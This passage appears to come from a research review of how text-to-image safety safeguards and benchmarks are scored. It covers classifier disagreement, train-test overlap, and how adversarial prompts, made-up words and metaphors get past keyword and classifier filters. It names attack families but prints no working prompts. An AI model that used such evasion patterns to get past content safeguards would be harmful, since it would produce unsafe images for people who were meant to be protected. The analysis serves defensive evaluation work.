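Some generators use a vision-language model as their encoder. If the user's picture passes through the same encoder as the text, a classifier or edit at its output could take both into account. A guard that examines the latent, like InGuard's last stage, should work however the unsafe content enters the generator, but InGuard tests it only with text prompts. CSTI would depend on how the generator applies guidance. If both runs receive the user's picture and only the text changes, most of the picture's influence would cancel out.

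## How these safeguards are tested, and how far the scores can be trusted

Most published results for these safeguards come from generating images with a set of unsafe prompts and using an image classifier to count the unsafe ones. Researchers also run harmless prompts, usually COCO captions, to check how much the safeguard harms ordinary images. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, and it spares people from looking at thousands of disturbing images. But the scores depend heavily on the classifier, the prompts and the settings, so a difference between two safeguards' scores may come from any of these.

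### Two classifiers, two scores

Yuan and colleagues graded the pictures from their main PromptGuard test once with MHSC and once with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that judges image safety. The table gives the unsafe ratios in per cent.

| Safeguard | Sexual, MHSC | Sexual, LlavaGuard | Violent, MHSC | Violent, LlavaGuard | Political, MHSC | Political, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
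| None | 71.17 | 72.17 | 30.00 | 43.67 | 36.17 | 21.83 |
| UCE | 1.83 | 11.33 | 8.17 | 17.67 | 29.83 | 19.83 |
| SLD, maximum | 36.33 | 33.34 | 9.67 | 16.83 | 37.33 | 8.00 |
| PromptGuard | 1.50 | 3.83 | 5.17 | 11.83 | 12.17 | 7.23 |

The classifiers MHSC and LlavaGuard flag almost the same number of sexual pictures from the unprotected model, but LlavaGuard flags six times as many unsafe pictures from UCE as MHSC does. Whether SLD appears to work on political prompts also depends on the classifier. MHSC flags slightly more unsafe pictures with SLD than without it, while LlavaGuard flags 63% fewer.

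PromptGuard's two averages, 5.84% and 6.18%, are close only because differences between the categories nearly cancel. LlavaGuard is stricter on sexual and violent pictures and more lenient on political and disturbing ones.

UCE's sexual ratio of 1.83% may also be a mistake. Its four category figures average 11.92%, but its printed MHSC average is 12.54%. A sexual ratio of about 4.3% would produce the printed average, and LlavaGuard's figure would still be more than twice as high.

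A short calculation shows why classifiers can agree about an unprotected model and disagree about a good safeguard. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe pictures, *h* the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of safe pictures that it wrongly flags. The measured ratio is then

*m* = *h* · *u* + *f* · (1 − *u*)

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of unsafe pictures (*h*) and 5% of safe ones (*f*). If 70% of a generator's pictures are unsafe, it scores 64.5%, which is close to the truth. With a perfect safeguard, it scores 5%, all from false alarms. Once a safeguard works well, its score therefore depends mostly on the classifier's errors.

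Small differences between scores near zero are also weak evidence that one safeguard is better than another. The MHSC percentages are consistent with a test of 600 pictures per category. If so, PromptGuard left 9 unsafe sexual pictures and UCE left 11.

### When the grader is also the teacher

A classifier used to reward a safeguard during training is unreliable for evaluating it. Wu and colleagues used Q16 both to train and to evaluate POSI, but their separate check with MHSC suggests that this overlap doesn't explain POSI's overall result.

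IPR, the later rewriter that checks each picture, is more concerning because its reward used the same kind of image score, and most of its advantage over POSI on I2P disappeared when the images were scored with MHSC.

A safeguard can also inherit the blind spots of the classifier used to train it. In POSI's test, sexual prompts had the highest unsafe ratio of the six categories, 63%, but the lowest average Q16 confidence, 0.26, so NudeNet must have done most of the flagging. POSI's reward bases its safety term on Q16 confidence. At 0.26, that term is already 3.7 out of a possible 5, so POSI had little to gain from removing nudity.

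*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, found the same weakness in Q16. When Q16 filtered the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 83.4% of prompts for explicit pornography still produced it, compared with 97.6% without the filter.

Still, POSI lowered the unsafe ratio on its own sexual test prompts from 48% to 19%, as measured by MHSC. It may instead have learned from GPT-3.5's example rewrites to remove nudity. Those examples came from I2P, so POSI may have been less prepared for more explicit requests.

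### Training and test prompts from the same source

POSI was trained on about 94% of I2P, and its main test prompts came from the rest. These were new to the model but came from the same website as the training prompts and had the same style and vocabulary, so a good score on them doesn't establish that the rewriter can handle requests written elsewhere. POSI did at least as well on template prompts, which came from another source.

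Taking training and test prompts from the same source doesn't always inflate the scores. Hu and colleagues trained SafeText on prompts from Civitai and used other Civitai prompts in one of their tests. SafeText removed 99.0% of the nudity in that test, and between 98.7% and 99.4% on three sets of prompts from other sources.

Safe-CLIP, the older retrained encoder, shows a stronger sign of the problem. Its developers trained it on part of ViSU, a collection covering 20 kinds of harm. When Park and colleagues tested nine safeguards on another part of ViSU, Safe-CLIP had the lowest unsafe ratio, 9.0%, compared with 11.5% for their own CALM and 32.0% for the unprotected model. But on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time against Safe-CLIP and 7.6% against CALM.

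The ViSU test used 200 pictures per method, so Safe-CLIP's lead is 5 pictures. Safe-CLIP also lost that lead on ViSU's sexual prompts, where 14.3% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 3.1% against CALM.

Tests on supposedly unfamiliar prompts can be less demanding than they sound. Qi and colleagues trained SafeGuider on META and MMA-Diffusion and describe the other four attack sets as out-of-domain. They also divide attacks into two families. One, which includes META, substitutes euphemisms for explicit words, and the other, which includes MMA-Diffusion, injects odd symbols. Each of the other four sets belongs to one of these families, so the test covers new prompts but no new kind of attack.

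### The same safeguard in different papers

Yuan and colleagues retested POSI to compare it with PromptGuard. They and POSI's developers both used the MHSC classifier, so the table compares their results under it. The ratios are percentages.

| Test of POSI | Without POSI | With POSI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, all prompts | 25 | 13 | 48% |
| Yuan and colleagues, average | 39.21 | 27.88 | 29% |
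| Wu and colleagues, sexual | 48 | 19 | 60% |
| Yuan and colleagues, sexual | 71.17 | 45.17 | 37% |
| Wu and colleagues, violent | 27 | 20 | 26% |
| Yuan and colleagues, violent | 30.00 | 18.50 | 38% |

POSI looks much weaker overall in the second test, but the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Yuan and colleagues trained their own copy of the rewriter from the published instructions. They also took sexual prompts from NSFW-200 because they considered the ones in I2P low quality.

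POSI's average reduction of 29% includes political content, which wasn't one of POSI's categories and which POSI barely changed. Without that category, the reduction would be 36%.

POSI did better on violence in the second test. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues took their violent prompts from I2P. If their copy of POSI used the original training data, it had probably been trained on most of those prompts.

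Later papers also tested PromptGuard, GuardT2I and Latent Guard. The results in the table come from different prompts, so they show how widely scores vary, not which score is correct.

| Safeguard | Developers' own result | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Lowered the average unsafe ratio from 39.21% to 5.84% | Jing and colleagues: from 38.19% to 6.22% |
| GuardT2I | Attacks succeeded 11.68% of the time with 5% false positives | Li and colleagues: missed 58–60% of unsafe prompts with 5% false positives; Wang and colleagues: missed 29% and flagged 7.8% of COCO captions; Qi and colleagues: flagged 48% of COCO captions |
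| Latent Guard | AUROC of 0.913 to 0.944 on concepts absent from training | Li and colleagues: missed 57–60% with 5% false positives; Wang and colleagues: missed 50% and flagged 14% of COCO captions |

Jing and colleagues largely reproduced PromptGuard's result, though they used the same generator and the same four categories. GuardT2I and Latent Guard did much worse on new prompts. All these later tests were run by teams presenting a competing method. Such teams usually tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, so their figures may understate how well older safeguards work.

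Even concept erasure, a common baseline, gets very different scores in different papers. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, the DES paper reports an unsafe ratio of 8.50% for the erasure method ESD, while Park and colleagues report 62.7%. Both used NudeNet. The first test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the second used version 1.4, but these are too similar to explain a sevenfold difference. NudeNet's settings probably matter more, since each team has to choose which body parts count and how confident the detector must be. The unprotected models also scored differently, at 73.93% in the first test and 96.2% in the second. The teams may also have used different versions of ESD.

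Papers on nudity also use two kinds of score that are easy to confuse. SafeText and SafeGuider report how many exposed body parts disappeared, while PromptGuard and DES report how many pictures remain unsafe. If 100 pictures each show five exposed parts without a safeguard and one with it, the safeguard has removed 80% of the exposed parts, but all 100 pictures are still unsafe.

Scores for harmless pictures also vary between papers. For unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, Yuan and colleagues report a CLIP score of 26.52 and Park and colleagues report 31.2, probably because they used different versions of CLIP. This gap is larger than the drop most safeguards cause, so readers can compare only the change within each paper.

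A model's LPIPS ranking can reverse depending on which images its output is compared with. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best LPIPS score in PromptGuard's comparison but the worst on COCO in SafeText's. PromptGuard compares each picture with a COCO photograph, which no generator would reproduce from a caption alone. All nine systems in PromptGuard's test scored between 0.625 and 0.655, so LPIPS barely distinguished them. SafeText compares each picture with the original model's output, which penalises any separately trained model.

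### Why COCO captions are an easy check

Very few COCO captions mention wounds, bare skin, weapons or protest, so a safeguard could refuse every request about surgery and still leave nearly all images generated from these captions unchanged.

The harder cases are harmless requests that share words and images with unsafe ones. A medical illustrator may need a picture of an open wound, an art teacher one of a classical nude, and a newspaper one of a riot. The embeddings of these requests can lie close to those of unsafe prompts, so a safeguard that catches more unsafe requests is also likely to catch more harmless ones.

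The linear classifier that Park and colleagues trained on text embeddings wrongly flagged 27% of harmless terms from fields close to unsafe content. Their list includes "first aid", "museum exhibit" and "fish market", so not every term on it is a difficult case. A list of only the closest terms might produce a higher false-positive rate.

The problem also appears with whole prompts. When Li and colleagues set GuardT2I to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones at more than five times that rate. An operator who looked only at the 5% figure would badly underestimate the number of complaints.

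Counting refusals isn't enough to test safeguards that always return a picture. If a user asks for a surgeon closing a wound, PromptGuard might return a picture of a surgeon holding a clipboard. The CLIP score might fall only slightly because the picture still shows a surgeon, even though it omits the procedure the user asked for. A better test would list the details each harmless prompt requires and have people check whether the picture includes them.

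Definitions of harm also make the scores harder to trust, because an unsafe ratio can count legitimate pictures as unsafe, as PromptGuard's does with protests. Park and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each harm was present and counted even "weak, ambiguous, symbolic, or contextual evidence" as a yes. This broad definition helps to find subtle harm, but it also raises a safeguard's score for removing legitimate material.

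### T2I-RiskyPrompt: a broader set of prompts

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* is meant to fix some of these problems. It has 6,432 prompts in six main categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright and politics) and 14 narrower ones. Zhang and colleagues drew the categories from the usage policies of seven companies and image services.

The team began with 12,251 prompts from older collections, GPT-4o and other sources, then used GPT-4o to rewrite them so that the risky content was clear. They removed near-duplicates, assigned categories with GPT-4o and checked them by hand. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, discarded any prompt whose pictures lacked the intended content, and recorded which visible elements made each remaining picture risky.

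*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports that 74.1% of the pictures generated from its prompts are risky, compared with 32.0% for I2P and 51.2% for T2ISafety, another 2025 collection with about 70,000 prompts. This makes it a more efficient test. But its prompts are worded more clearly than many real requests, so it is less useful for studying safeguards against vague or accidental prompts.

The grader is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It receives a description of the risky elements expected from the prompt and checks whether the picture contains them. Zhang and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy, much better than older detectors. Checking only for these elements makes grading easier, but the grader can miss other harms. For example, if a safeguard replaced a requested weapon with nudity, the grader would probably label the picture safe.

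The generator makes two pictures for each prompt, and the benchmark counts the prompt as risky if either picture is unsafe. If each picture has an independent 50% chance of being unsafe, the risk ratio is 75%. The benchmark's scores therefore tend to be higher than unsafe ratios that count each picture separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including negative prompts, SLD, SAFREE and UCE. None protected well against every kind of risk. SPEED, which edits the generator's weights, lowered the risk ratio for political content from 91.4% to 20.1% but left copyright at 85.4%, slightly above the unprotected model's 82.6%. MACE, which fine-tunes the denoiser, worked well in most categories. However, after training on the four categories from pornography to illegal activities, its CLIP score on harmless prompts fell from 30.97 to 25.08.

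Copyright was particularly difficult because logos and cartoon characters have little in common visually. TRCE, which changes how the generator handles both text and images, did best on copyright, with a risk ratio of 15.7%. TRCE and the benchmark share four authors, so the result isn't fully independent.

The team also placed five filters around the same generator. The table gives the risk ratio in per cent after filtering, for all 14 categories and for three of them.

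| Filter | Average | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 97.6 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Keyword list | 11.9 | 2.1 | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| Text classifier | 24.7 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 58.8 |
| LAION's image classifier | 66.2 | 17.2 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| Q16 | 51.0 | 83.4 | 25.0 | 79.0 |
| All four together | 8.9 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 3.0 |

The average for the text classifier comes from its 14 category figures. The paper prints 17.0%, which doesn't match them.

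Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in pictures. The test favours that conclusion, because GPT-4o had made the prompts explicit and the team wrote the keyword list to cover the benchmark's own categories. The comparison counts only risky prompts that get through, so a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score of zero. An operator therefore can't use these figures to choose a filter.

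The benchmark doesn't include POSI, PromptGuard, GuardT2I, SafeGuider, SafeText or DES. Its results for other defences suggest that how well a defence blocks nudity doesn't reliably predict how well it blocks copyrighted or political content. Most text-side safeguards have barely been tested on those two categories.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many robustness tests use a fixed list of adversarial prompts, each created to work against a particular system, often the unprotected generator or an older defence. A new safeguard may block these prompts because it disturbs the exact pattern they rely on, even if slightly different prompts would still work.

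Stable Diffusion 2.1 has no text-side safeguard, but it uses a different text encoder from version 1.4, and its developers filtered its training images. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, switching from 1.4 to 2.1 lowered the unsafe ratio by 36% on ordinary sexual prompts and by 59% on MMA-Diffusion's made-up words, which depend more on the encoder. The filtered training data should affect both sets of prompts, so the extra drop probably comes partly from the new encoder. SafeText and DES also change the encoder, so they may get some of the same advantage on fixed attacks without having removed the underlying weakness.

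An informed attacker searches for a new prompt that gets past the finished system. Attack success rates usually rise when researchers test this, and they rose sharply for both DES and AEIOU.

A filter's score also depends on the type of attack used to test it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, made-up words got past the keyword list but not the text classifier, while metaphors written by a language model often got past the text classifier. A filter can therefore look strong if the test includes only attacks aimed at a different kind of filter.

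A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of security, because a better search might succeed. To make the result useful, a team should report what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and whether the attack works against a version of the defence with a known flaw. A service that limits repeated attempts may be safer than it appears in a test with unlimited access.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.x to newer generators

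Most of these scores come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Newer generators follow instructions better, including instructions to draw something harmful. The average risk ratio in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* was 79.0% for version 1.4, 88.9% for FLUX and 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. The benchmark kept only prompts that worked on those two newer models, which inflates their scores. But HiDream and Janus-Pro, which were not used to select the prompts, also reached 90.3% and 88.8%.

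The table lists results for PromptGuard and CALM on several generators. The PromptGuard rows give unsafe ratios and the CALM rows give the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks, all in per cent.

| Safeguard and test | Generator | Without | With | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, four categories | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39.21 | 5.84 | 85% |
| PromptGuard, four categories | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 39.13 | 5.53 | 86% |
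| PromptGuard, sexual vector alone | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.17 | 3.50 | 95% |
| PromptGuard, sexual vector alone | SDXL | 51.00 | 23.50 | 54% |
| PromptGuard, sexual vector alone | DeepFloyd IF | 45.00 | 21.50 | 52% |
| CALM | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7 | 7.6 | 90% |
| CALM | SDXL | 69.6 | 24.1 | 65% |
| CALM | FLUX.1 | 73.4 | 43.0 | 41% |
| CALM | SANA1.5 | 39.2 | 16.5 | 58% |
| CALM | OmniGen2 | 62.0 | 19.0 | 69% |

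PromptGuard's vectors worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without retraining. This transfer was easy because versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same text encoder and were both trained further from version 1.2. Yuan and colleagues trained new vectors for SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, but these gave much weaker protection.

The figures for the sexual vector come from the best of seven values of λ, the setting that balances PromptGuard's two training aims. The best value for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 0.7, which left unsafe ratios of 42.5% on SDXL and 39.0% on DeepFloyd IF. An operator would therefore have to retune the method for each generator.

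CALM needs no training, so Park and colleagues only had to run its word lists through each generator's own encoder. It reduced successful attacks on every generator they tested, but most on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The pictures also matched their prompts less closely on some newer models. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.1 to 28.6 on FLUX.1 and from 32.4 to 29.6 on SANA1.5, but rose slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

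Hu and colleagues tested SafeText on five further models: SDXL, Dreamlike Photoreal, LCM Dreamshaper, Openjourney and Juggernaut X. It removed between 90.2% and 95.0% of the nudity on I2P prompts, compared with 99.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is still strong protection, but the share of nudity left is five to ten times as large. The five models cover only two designs, because Dreamlike Photoreal, LCM Dreamshaper and Openjourney all descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Juggernaut X is a version of SDXL. Both designs use CLIP-type encoders, so the test does not cover models that use T5.

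Qi and colleagues report that SafeGuider also works on Flux.1 after they retrained its classifier for T5. This is useful evidence because T5, unlike CLIP, isn't trained to summarize the prompt in the final row. That row may still contain enough information for a classifier, but developers have to show this separately for each encoder.

Park and colleagues repeated their analysis of unsafe subspaces on two other encoders, T5 and the larger OpenCLIP encoder in SDXL. The pattern was the same, though with T5 all groups of terms lost more of their original meaning. These tests support the claim that the trade-off between coverage and selectivity isn't peculiar to one version of CLIP. But they measure only embeddings, so they don't show how well any safeguard keeps a T5-based generator from producing unsafe images.

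The largest gap is in testing on generators that use a language model or vision-language model as their text encoder. SANA1.5 uses Gemma, while OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image use Qwen2.5-VL. CALM reports results on SANA1.5 and OmniGen2, and InGuard reports results on Qwen-Image. PromptGuard, GuardT2I, SafeGuider, SafeText and DES report no results on encoders of this kind. Closed commercial generators are even harder to assess, because outside researchers can test a prompt rewriter on them but can't inspect or change their embeddings.
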